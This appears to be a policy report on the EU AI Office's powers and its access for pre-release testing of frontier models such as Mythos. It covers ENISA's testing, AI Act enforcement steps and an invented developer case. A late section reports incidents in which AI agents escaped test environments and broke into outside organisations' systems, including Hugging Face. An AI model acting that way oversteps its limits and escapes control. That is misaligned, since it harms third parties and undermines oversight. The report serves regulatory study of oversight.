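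Regnier's cautious wording was justified because the two sides had not agreed terms. Pisonero Hernández reported in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that, according to an unnamed source close to the talks, the priority was a framework for secure access. An ENISA source told the same reporter that access was "not yet confirmed". The European side was also concerned about its own systems. AFP reported that the parties still had to settle how much access Anthropic would get to them through Mythos. An agency that runs an outside company's model on its own software may reveal where that software is weak.

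An ENISA official said the agency was also setting up the organisation and procedures it would need for an evaluation, according to it-daily's *Anthropic Opens Mythos AI Hacking Model to EU Review*. Some of the delay may therefore have come from the European side, although no public account shows how long the preparations took.

On 1 July the Commission said in a statement that the offer "has not yet concretely materialized in effective access". MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) linked the delay to the American restriction on foreign access to Anthropic's models. The Commission said it would step up its talks with the company. The United States had lifted the restriction by mid-July, but ENISA's access became public only in September, so the restriction explains at most part of the delay.

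### ENISA begins testing

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. He said the agency had earlier received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (*EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, The New Indian Express, 2026, another AFP report). This is the first on-record confirmation that an EU body was testing either model.

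ENISA got access to Mythos 156 days after the first restricted release in April and 101 days after Regnier's statement of 1 June. It tested a later version, Mythos 5, which Anthropic had offered only to approved partners since June, so it was about three months behind that version's first recipients. By September Anthropic had also released Mythos 5.1, again to selected users and with different safeguards, so ENISA was apparently not testing Anthropic's newest model.

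ENISA's access became public 39 days after the Commission's powers over general-purpose models began to apply, and The Next Web treated it as an early example of the AI Act at work. Regnier instead credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. Nothing he said suggests that the Commission had used a legal power to obtain the model, so the access looks voluntary. The threat of compulsion may still have encouraged Anthropic to agree. The Commission has not said whether outside pressure made a difference.

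### The five questions applied to each episode

The table applies the five questions about access to each episode.

| Episode | When | Who | Which version | How deep | On what terms | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical meetings | From August 2025 | AI Office | No known model | Discussion | Code of Practice | Press report |
| First Mythos preview | Restricted release on 7 April 2026 | About 40 partners and UK AISI, but no EU body | Preview | No EU access | Project Glasswing | On record for the AI Office's lack of access; press for the rest |
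| Offer of GPT-5.5-Cyber | About 11 May, after the limited preview began | AI Office, according to OpenAI; undecided, according to the Commission | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Unknown | Voluntary, to address security concerns | On record for the offer; company document for the preview |
| Offer of Mythos | About 1 June, with no working access by 1 July | ENISA | Mythos, exact version unclear | Unknown | Still under negotiation | On record for the offer; unnamed sources for membership of Glasswing |
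| GPT-6 Astra | By 10 September; OpenAI's release began on 3 September | ENISA | Unknown configuration | Unknown | Unknown | On record |
| Mythos 5 | By 10 September, about three months into its restricted release | ENISA | Mythos 5, unknown configuration | Unknown | Apparently voluntary | On record |

Nothing public shows whether ENISA could switch off safeguards, read reasoning traces or see either company's own test results. It could have the kind of access that UK AISI had in 2025, or little more than the approved partners had. Regnier's statement is consistent with both, although they would be very different arrangements.

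The purpose of ENISA's testing is also only partly clear. In June Regnier said access to Mythos was important for getting "a clear picture on the potential risks". Bloomberg's unnamed sources said ENISA was part of Project Glasswing, whose main purpose is defending software. ENISA is a cybersecurity agency, so defence is the most likely use, but neither the agency nor the Commission appears to have published a test plan or any results.

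### Evidence that the AI Office had more

The documented access went to ENISA, mainly for cyber defence, and ENISA received Mythos 5 only after Anthropic's chosen partners did. No public source up to early December 2026 appears to show the AI Office testing a model before deployment. Four pieces of evidence could count against this reading of the record.

If Schaefer's report on GPT-5.5-Cyber is correct, the Office has received a model. But OpenAI had begun its limited preview on 7 May, so this would not be pre-deployment access.

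GPT-6 Astra is a better candidate for early access. Regnier said on 10 September that ENISA had received it "previously", but gave no date. The Next Web inferred that ENISA got the model within about a week of its release on 3 September. His statement would also fit ENISA receiving it in August, before OpenAI released Astra to anyone. In that case ENISA, though not the EU regulator, would have had pre-deployment access.

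Anthropic may also have offered Mythos more widely than it seemed. It-daily, citing an unnamed Commission official, reported that Anthropic had invited "the European Union and its cybersecurity agency", which could mean that it was willing to let Commission staff use the model too. Regnier, a spokesperson speaking on the record, mentioned only ENISA, and those statements are better evidence than a paraphrase of an unnamed official. The broader wording is still a reason not to say that Anthropic deliberately excluded the AI Office.

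Confidential testing by the Office is the hardest possibility to rule out. The Commission's silence in April shows that it doesn't always disclose what the Office has. Sioli's answer rules out access to Mythos before 6 May, but nobody seems to have asked her in public about the many less controversial models that developers released in the same period, and the evidence that the Office lacked access to those is much weaker. However, the Commission was under heavy pressure over Mythos and had a strong reason to mention any similar access it already had, and it readily announced ENISA's access.

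### Plans for testing before release

The Commission's plans suggest that it thought the EU had too little capacity to test models before release. In its July Action Plan, the Commission promises to "step up" this capacity and notes that most leading organisations doing such tests are outside the EU. It will therefore fund a European evaluation centre whose work must include cybersecurity. The centre should be operational in 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

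The press release also says that advanced models must be evaluated before they reach the EU market. According to the fuller plan, the AI Act requires developers to assess the risks, so this statement is not evidence that the AI Office tests each model first. The planned centre would be an outside evaluator for developers, not part of the Office, and its reports would support the Office's regulatory work.

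Two other parts of the plan, both scheduled for the last quarter of 2026, deal with access for cyber defence. The first is a blueprint to guide developers in giving European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. It would set criteria for choosing recipients and include measures for cases where a developer or a foreign government withdraws access. It would create no new obligations for developers.

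The second is a secure testing platform run by ENISA and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. Participants would arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs. The platform would test how useful a model is for tasks such as finding and repairing software flaws, and the Commission does not intend it for checking compliance with the AI Act. If ENISA's work on Mythos 5 is also separate from regulation, its results may be of limited use to the Office's investigators even if ENISA shares them.

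Statements since September have not mentioned any testing by the AI Office. The Office took its first formal step under its new powers on 24 August, when it sent a set of requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, December). By early November, Hungary had proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier AI companies, according to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026). The proposal would make less sense if the Office already had close access to models under development.

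Virkkunen gave the fullest recent account on 9 November, in an interview with four journalists in Lisbon. The Office had asked the largest companies how they used outside experts to test their models, and was analysing their answers. It had also sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments. She said the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026).

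## What the AI Act lets the AI Office demand

The Commission used the mildest of its formal powers over general-purpose models when it sent requests for information in August 2026. The AI Act also lets it demand access to a model, require changes to it, take it off the EU market and fine its developer.

The AI Office can also achieve a good deal without using its formal powers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* calls the Office's regular technical talks with developers "a first tool of choice", and the Office may turn to its powers where talks are not enough. Starting with talks is a policy rather than a legal requirement, so a developer cannot insist on them before it receives a formal request.

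### Requests for information

A first letter may follow from the Office's own monitoring of compliance with the Act and with codes of practice, or from a complaint. Under the text in Springlex's *Article 89 Monitoring actions* (2024), a business that builds on a developer's model can report an alleged infringement, giving the facts and the rules it thinks the developer broke.

*Article 91* of the AI Act lets the Commission ask developers for the documentation the Act already requires them to draw up, and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

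The Office may invite the developer to a structured dialogue before sending the letter, and again before requesting access to a model or corrective measures. At the access stage, the dialogue covers the developer's internal testing, its safeguards and its procedures for reducing risk. The Office can skip the dialogue, and declining an invitation is not on the list of finable conduct.

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

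The Office can also act on a "qualified alert" from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. The panel can send an alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for a model with systemic risk. The Commission appointed the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

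*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the procedure for alerts. An alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, which means 31 votes if all 60 seats are filled. The Office can ask the panel for more information, and once the alert is complete, it has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert.

The panel member leading a task can also ask the Commission to request documents and other information from a developer for that work, if a third of the members (20 of 60) support the request. The Office can refuse if it considers it unnecessary or disproportionate. The panel can therefore influence the Office, but it cannot force the Office or a developer to act.

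### The grounds for an evaluation

The European Commission's *Article 92* lists two grounds on which the Office may evaluate a model. The first is to assess whether the developer complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so the Commission has to request documents first. The second is to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel. The words "in particular" suggest that the Office can act without an alert. This ground also does not require an earlier request for documents, so it could be faster, but it covers only models with systemic risk.

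On either ground, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which consists of representatives of the member states. The Board has no veto.

A request for access must state its legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for failing to provide it. Article 92 does not specify whether the model must already be on the market, so the answer depends on other parts of the Act.

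### What testers can see

Article 92 mentions access through programming interfaces or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The details are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). It entered into force on 10 August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) notes, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply. The Commission may ask for:

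- access through a programming interface
- internal access, up to and beyond what the developer's own employees have
- the source code
- the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training and which anyone with suitable hardware could use to run a copy
- the computing infrastructure that hosts the model
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while using the model

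The access must suit the aims of the evaluation, so a test of how well a chatbot refuses dangerous requests would hardly justify a demand for the model's weights. The Commission must issue a formal decision specifying the technical means, components and conditions of access. It can also set minimum speeds and capacity, which stops a developer from offering an interface too slow for thousands of test runs.

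Developers must ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation. The regulation does not name safeguards as such a constraint. But if the evaluation is meant to measure a model's hacking ability, a version that refuses every hacking request would probably not meet this requirement.

The Commission may also require a developer to switch off any logs of what the testers do. This makes it harder for the developer to work out which tests the Commission uses and prepare the next model for them. It would also make the evaluation very different from UK AISI's close collaboration with OpenAI in 2025. The Commission could choose to share its findings early, but neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation obliges it to.

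On paper, this is deeper access than UK AISI is known to have had. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned weights when describing the access it gave the institute. Article 92 doesn't mention weights either, so a developer could argue that the implementing regulation goes further than the Act allows. The argument would be hard to win because the article's phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad.

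### Who does the testing

The Office has few staff for this work, but the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list created by such a call, or through a procedure under the EU's financial rules. It may also appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly.

The Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff and resources when judging whether experts are independent. It must also consider any contracts with the developer concerned or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. An evaluator that has just done paid work for a developer may struggle to qualify, which could exclude some people with recent experience of testing frontier models.

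The regulation gives developers' secrets some protection. Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain suitable security throughout their appointment, and the Commission must check their security arrangements beforehand. A developer can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. The Commission may end the appointment if the developer proves "manifestly and unequivocally" that the expert does not meet the criteria.

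### Corrective measures

The Commission can ask a developer to change its conduct or its model under the powers set out in the European Commission's *Article 93*. It may request three kinds of measure:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU
- measures to reduce risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
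- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

The Act describes the AI Office's demands as requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one. If a developer offers to reduce a systemic risk during a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the offer binding and take no further action.

The first kind of measure does not cover Article 55, which contains the main safety duties for models with systemic risk. The second kind depends on an evaluation, which a developer can prevent by refusing access. The Commission could still restrict or withdraw the model, since Article 93 does not tie that measure to an evaluation, but it would have to show that such a drastic step was necessary and appropriate without having tested the model.

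The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. These measures can include keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight. Articles 91 to 93 and 101 do not mention interim measures, so a developer might challenge this power too.

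### Fines and the rights of the developer

The European Commission's *Article 101* allows fines on four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure, and failing to give access for an evaluation. In each case the Commission must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The maximum fine on any of these grounds is 3 percent of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher figure for companies with a turnover above €500 million.

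The expected fine is lower than the ceiling because the Commission has to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and whether the amount is proportionate. It must also take into account commitments the developer made under Article 93 or in a code of practice.

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. The developer may then ask to see the Commission's file, and it receives every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. Only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the developer has named to the Commission can see the unredacted file, and in exceptional cases the Commission may withhold documents even from them. Springlex's *Article 94 Procedural rights of economic operators of the general-purpose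 AI model* (2024) shows that developers also have the procedural rights given to businesses by the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance.

The Commission sets most other deadlines and may extend them if the developer gives good reasons. It has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each request for information or access, and each invitation to a structured dialogue, restarts that period, up to a general limit of ten years. Court proceedings can extend that limit.

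### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus, a law meant to simplify its rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not amend any of the articles between 77 and 95, or Article 101, so the powers over models stayed as they were.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. The Office alone now supervises a system if the same company or group developed both the system and the model, as with ChatGPT. There are some exceptions, such as certain systems for courts and the police.

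For these systems, the Office can inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It can order a company to provide access to the system and explain it. It can also fine a company that resists up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day it does so. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day. Article 101 refers to periodic penalties for developers of models, but it does not set a rate or specify when the Commission may impose them.

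A developer that refused access to its model could therefore still face an inspection of the chatbot built on it. But inspectors have a right of entry only within the EU, and American developers keep much of their staff and equipment elsewhere. The Omnibus also doesn't make clear how far an order about a chatbot would cover the underlying model.

### A refusal from first letter to fine

Suppose Halden, the invented developer of H4, has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion and sells H4 in the EU. The Commission wants to know whether Halden properly assessed H4's ability to break into computer systems. The dates below are also invented, and the only fixed period is the minimum of 21 days Halden has to reply to the preliminary findings.

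| Date | Step | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2027 | The Commission requests Halden's hacking test results within four weeks | Article 91 |
| 1 March | Halden sends a summary but withholds the detailed results | Article 91 |
| March | The Office holds a structured dialogue and consults the AI Board | Article 92 |
| 5 April | The Commission demands access to H4 without safeguards by 26 April | Article 92 |
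| 26 April | Halden offers only the version that its customers use | Article 92 |
| 10 May | The Commission opens proceedings | Implementing regulation |
| 14 June | The Commission sends its preliminary findings | Article 101 |
| 5 July | Earliest possible deadline for Halden's reply | Implementing regulation |
| October | The Commission fines Halden for failing to give access | Article 101 |

The Commission could fine Halden up to €600 million. If it judged 1 percent proportionate, Halden would pay €200 million. Halden could then appeal to the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

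The Commission can fine Halden for the refusal without showing that H4 is dangerous or that Halden's safety work was poor. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, described blocking an evaluation as "finable on its own" in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Halden might argue that it gave access by offering the public version. The Commission would probably answer that the safeguards materially impeded the evaluation. It could also fine Halden for the summary Halden sent in March, if that was an incomplete answer to the first request.

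After the fine, the Commission would still not have the version of H4 it asked for. Its stronger threat is to restrict sales. If Halden earned 15 percent of its turnover in the EU, or €3 billion a year, six months off the market would cost it €1.5 billion in revenue, two and a half times the maximum fine. But if Halden knew an evaluation would reveal a serious breach, the fines alone might not persuade it to cooperate, because the maximum fine is the same for refusing as for the breach.

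### Findings as evidence

If Halden gave access instead, the Commission could use what it found as evidence against the company. One of the two purposes of an evaluation is to assess whether a developer complies with the Act. The Commission may evaluate a model before opening proceedings, and nothing in the rules requires it to disregard the results once proceedings begin. Although the implementing regulation generally protects confidential material, it leaves the Commission free to disclose and use information "necessary to prove an infringement".

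The position is slightly less clear for an evaluation that began as an investigation of systemic risk. The Commission could probably use its findings to support a fine, because neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation prevents this. That is an interpretation of the text rather than settled law, since the Commission's powers are so new.

A worrying test result is not in itself an infringement. Suppose the testers find that H4 can break into hospital software. If Halden had reported this ability to the Office and put effective protections in place, the result would support its account. If Halden had reported that H4 could not do this, the result would suggest that its assessment was inadequate. An internal record of the same result from before launch could also help prove that the company acted intentionally.

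The Omnibus has a recital on sharing information between the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms. For AI systems in very large platforms or search engines, it would let the Commission use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. It would not stop the Commission from using information obtained under the AI Act to fine a developer under that Act.

Volunteering access would not clearly protect a developer from enforcement. None of these provisions grants immunity for what the Office learns from a model or document that a developer hands over voluntarily. Article 101 does not list voluntary access among the factors that reduce a fine, although the Commission must take into account formal commitments, including those in the Code of Practice. A developer that wanted its test results kept out of an enforcement case would have to seek that assurance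 separately.

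## Whether the powers reach a model before release

In the invented case, Halden was already selling H4 in the EU when the Commission demanded access. If H4 had still been in development, Halden could reasonably have argued that the AI Act did not cover it yet. UK AISI and CAISI try to test models before release. The AI Office can use its legal powers to get the same kind of access only if those powers apply before release. The Act's wording supports either reading, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

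### What the texts say

Many duties in the Act depend on "placing on the market", which means making a model available on the EU market for the first time. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), written for the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sets out the definitions. A developer makes a model available by supplying it for distribution or use on that market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The definition sets no minimum number of customers. The Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include a programming interface, a cloud service and a chatbot on a website.

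Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development before the developer places the model on the market or, for an AI system, puts it into service. The Act does apply to testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

Recital 97 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) is part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles. It exempts a developer's purely internal use of its own model from the duties, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". That may cancel the exemption for the most capable models, or the "relevant obligations" may be only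 those that apply after release.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life cycle as beginning at the start of the large pre-training run, the main stage of training, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won’t sign code of practice*. *EU Commission* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that whatever the same developer does to the model afterwards belongs to the same life cycle and never creates a new model. The guidelines show how the Commission intends to apply the Act, but they do not bind the courts.

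### The case for powers that begin at release

A developer that wanted to refuse early access could argue as follows:

1. The Act applies to developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market.
2. Its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point.
3. Article 2(8) also excludes the testing and development themselves.
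4. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate general-purpose models, so it covers only models that meet the definition.
5. The Commission therefore cannot demand access to a model that is still in development.

IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, also says that the Act regulates only models on the EU market. The Commission's corrective powers fit this reading. The Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, and a recall makes little sense for a model that has not been supplied. The interim measures in the 2026 implementing regulation include keeping a model off the market, which suggests that the powers apply before release, but an implementing regulation cannot widen the scope of the Act.

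The second step is weaker than it looks because the definition excludes models based on how developers use them, and a model that hundreds of employees rely on for daily work is no longer just a prototype. A developer could instead invoke Article 2(8), but that article covers research, testing and development activity, not ordinary office work.

### The case for duties that begin earlier

The Commission could start from duties that a developer has to perform before release:

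1. Article 52 requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the compute threshold, which can happen before training ends.
2. Article 55 requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks from a model's development, as well as from its release and use.
3. These duties would achieve little if they began only at release.
4. Articles 91 and 92 let the Commission check whether developers comply with their duties.
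5. The Commission may therefore ask for information about an unreleased model and, if that is not enough, test it.

The Commission has supported at least the first three steps. It accepts in a question-and-answer paper that some duties relate to the development stage, according to the legal database Lexis+, which gives notification as an example. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) reports that the Commission went further in September, telling her that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies from the start of the large pre-training run until the developer retires the model.

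The last step is open to doubt because the Act could require a developer to do certain work during development but let the Commission check it only after release. On this middle reading, Halden would have to assess H4's risks while training it, but the Commission could not ask for the assessment until Halden put H4 on sale. If Halden abandoned H4, the Commission would have nothing to enforce. This reading gives effect to both Article 2(8) and Article 55, and courts usually prefer that to a reading that makes one of them pointless.

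The middle reading doesn't fit the notification duty, because that duty can fall due months before release. Article 52 is therefore the best evidence that part of the Act applies to unreleased models. But it only requires the developer to send information to the Commission, which is much less than handing over a model.

Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as product legislation, built around when a product enters the market. A request for information before release looks defensible on the current text, but a demand for the model itself is much more doubtful. A developer could contest such a demand for longer than the few weeks in which pre-deployment testing is useful.

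The guidelines may let the Commission use its powers on an updated model before the update is released. Suppose Halden trains H4 further to produce H4.1. Under the guidelines, H4.1 is still the same model as H4, which is already on the market, so Halden would find it harder to argue that H4.1 has not yet been placed on the market during testing. If the courts accepted this reasoning, the Office could use its powers on many new versions before release, but not on a model from a new pre-training run. The Commission does not appear to have made this argument in public, and outsiders often don't know which versions share a training run.

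### Models that stay inside the company

Developers can use a model for a long time before they sell it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its public release. On the narrow reading, the AI Office would have no power over a model during that period, however capable it was or however much the developer used it.

Pistillo's main answer is that companies usually build a model into a system, such as a coding agent that can read and change their files. Under the Act, a developer puts a system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the EU. Recital 97 then treats the model inside the system as though the developer had placed it on the market. So if Halden gave its staff in Dublin a coding agent based on the unreleased H4, H4 would come within the Act. If only staff in San Francisco used the agent, the argument would be harder to make, although Pistillo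 suggests that the Act might still apply to the system if staff in Europe used its output.

This relies heavily on Recital 97, which can help a court interpret an article but cannot override it. The same recital contains the exemption for purely internal use, which the European Commission reads fairly narrowly. According to its *General FAQ*, a developer places a model on the market even by using it internally, if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A model that screens customers' messages for abuse would probably meet this test, but one that drafts internal memos probably wouldn't.

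A developer might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts models and systems that it develops and puts into service only for scientific research. Pistillo reads this narrowly, by analogy with EU chemicals law, which separates small experiments under controlled conditions from research aimed at a product. A small model trained to show how a particular fault arises could qualify, but one that helps engineers build the next commercial model probably could not.

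Even on Pistillo's reading, the Act would not cover research and testing done before a developer uses a model internally. But staff often begin using a model before outside testers see it. If Pistillo is right, the Office's powers could apply before UK AISI usually tests a model, at least for developers with staff in the EU.

### Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview is a hard case because Anthropic released it only to its Project Glasswing partners, rather than keeping it in-house or putting it on general sale. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, there is little doubt that it would count as a model with systemic risk. It is unclear whether Anthropic had placed it on the EU market.

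Whether Anthropic placed the preview on the EU market depends partly on where the partners used it. If Anthropic let an engineer in Munich use the preview for work, that looks like supply for use on the EU market, even if access was free and limited to a few people. If Anthropic restricted use to people outside the EU, it could say that it had not placed the model on the market. Amazon, Apple and Google all have large European operations, but public accounts do not show where their staff used the model.

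CMS also raises the possibility that someone outside the EU could use the model to hack software in the EU. The Act applies to some foreign companies when people in the EU use the output of their AI systems. But that rule refers to systems, not models, so it is unclear whether the Act's duties for models would apply.

CMS also thinks Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for research and testing, since Project Glasswing probably did not count as testing in real-world conditions. That is open to question, because the partners were already using Mythos as a working tool to test their own software, rather than helping Anthropic test Mythos.

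A restricted release can also be good safety practice. Mondaq's *New era of compliance in the EU for large general-purpose AI models* points out that guidance on reducing systemic risk recommends staged access and vetted users, much as Anthropic arranged for Mythos. If the first stages are outside the EU, a careful release may also delay when the AI Office can demand access, whether or not Anthropic intended that.

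Lending a model still in development to a European body is unlikely to count as placing it on the market. The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, does not treat the transfer of pre-production units for testing as market placement. But the guide was written with physical products in mind, so a developer might still want written confirmation from the Commission before sending the AI Office an unreleased model.

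### The dispute over models that escaped from tests

During developers' tests that came to light in summer 2026, AI models entered the systems of real organisations. OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models entered the systems of three outside organisations, and a Google model entered those of three companies.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Some lawyers doubt that the Act applies, arguing that its research exemption covers testing (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). An unnamed Commission official partly disagreed. According to the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, the official said that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if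 a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

That statement is narrower than what the Commission told Soares in September, which described duties that run from pre-training onwards. The two statements are consistent if the official meant that the Commission would not enforce those duties during an ordinary test. Otherwise, the Commission has taken two conflicting positions within a month.

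The official's position also has a gap, because placing a model on the market means supplying it, and a developer that loses control of a model has not supplied it to anyone. The Act does not list effects on the EU market as a separate trigger for the model duties. The official's idea may come from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refers to a significant impact on the EU market, but that definition does not determine when the Act starts to apply.

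The exception for real-world testing could extend the powers to a model before release. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a German report, mentions the exception when explaining why the position is unsettled. On a broad reading, a test that reaches another company's computers takes place in real-world conditions, even if the developer did not intend it to. However, the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which fits a planned product trial better than an escape.

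A developer could not rely on the exclusion for testing if its model was already on the EU market. The exclusion matters most for unreleased models, at least one of which was involved in the Hugging Face attack. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, and argues that companies cannot assume such models fall outside the Act.

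The Commission's response to an earlier incident suggests that it wants companies to report escapes during testing. In May, OpenAI's models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares reports that the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI did not submit a report the Act required. If the Act did require a report, at least one of its duties applied to models under test. But that is the Commission's reading, and OpenAI could still challenge it in court.

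Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, sees a practical limit even if the Commission wins the legal argument. He told Soares that a developer can say it has shut down the model in question and is using a different one. Restricting sales of a model would then achieve little.

### What the AI Office must receive

Lawyers disagree about access to models, but developers must send the AI Office some information before release either way. The first item is the Article 52 notification, which a developer must send without delay and at most two weeks after a model reaches the compute threshold or the developer learns that it will. The notification includes an estimate of the training compute and the method behind it. The developer can also argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, according to WilmerHale's *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union’s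 Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). One purpose of the notification is to help the Office anticipate new models, according to the recital on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Office can learn from it that a large model is coming, but not what the model will be able to do.

Developers that signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice have more obligations to the Office. They must have a safety framework, a document describing how the company assesses risks and which risks it would accept. A signatory has to adopt the framework within four weeks of the notification and at least two weeks before release, then give the Office an unredacted copy within five business days. The Code requires the full risk assessment of the model only to be complete before release, although CMS applies the framework's two-week deadline to it.

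In the Model Report, the developer must also explain why it considers the model's remaining risk acceptable. The report covers how the developer has used the model, including to develop other models, and outlines its plans for further development over the next six months. The Office should receive the report by the time the developer places the model on the market. The developer may deliver the full report up to 15 business days later if the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith and has received an interim report on time. The Office may therefore get its first full account of a model three weeks after customers start using it.

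The Code also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model, with two exceptions:

- The model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as one that has already gone through the full process.
- The developer looked early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and could not find any. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

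The AI Office does not have to be one of the evaluators. A developer could meet this requirement by hiring a private testing company, without ever showing the Office the model.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. xAI, which the article calls X, signed only the safety chapter, the relevant one here. Meta did not sign. It still has to notify the Commission of its largest models and comply with the Act, but it has not promised to deliver a Model Report on the Code's timetable, so the Office would have to ask it for equivalent information.

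### From training to release

The table shows the deadlines on a calendar for a hypothetical case in which H4 is Halden's first model above the compute threshold, Halden has signed the Code, and it releases H4 in the EU on 1 October 2026. UK AISI has no published timetable that applies to every model, but in the documented cases it usually tested near-final versions shortly before release. Its work on the safeguards for ChatGPT Agent began about two months before the launch. In the table, a comparable test of H4 falls six weeks before release.

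| Date in 2026 | What happens | What the AI Office receives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 March | Halden learns from its training plan that H4 will pass the threshold | Nothing yet |
| 16 March | Article 52 deadline | Notification with an estimate of training compute |
| 13 April | Deadline for adopting the safety framework, if Halden notified the Commission on 16 March | The framework, by 20 April |
| April to August | Halden trains H4 and checks its risks | Nothing automatically |
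| From 20 August | UK AISI tests a near-final version, if Halden agrees | Nothing automatically |
| September | Halden completes the full risk assessment, including outside evaluation | Nothing automatically |
| 1 October | Halden places H4 on the EU market | The Model Report, or an interim report |
| 22 October | Last day for a delayed report | The full Model Report |

The Office would know about H4 five months before UK AISI began testing, but it would know only that H4 was a large training run. By the time the Office had a detailed account of the model's risks, UK AISI could have tested H4 and Halden could have acted on the findings. The Office could ask Halden for more during those months, but if Halden refused, the Office would have to rely on the disputed reading of the Act.

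The Code's deadlines also depend on the EU release date, which the developer chooses. If Halden released H4 in the United States on 1 October but waited until December to offer it in the EU, the Model Report would not be due until December. By then, American customers could have been using H4 for two months.

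## How the AI Office has used its powers, compared with voluntary testing

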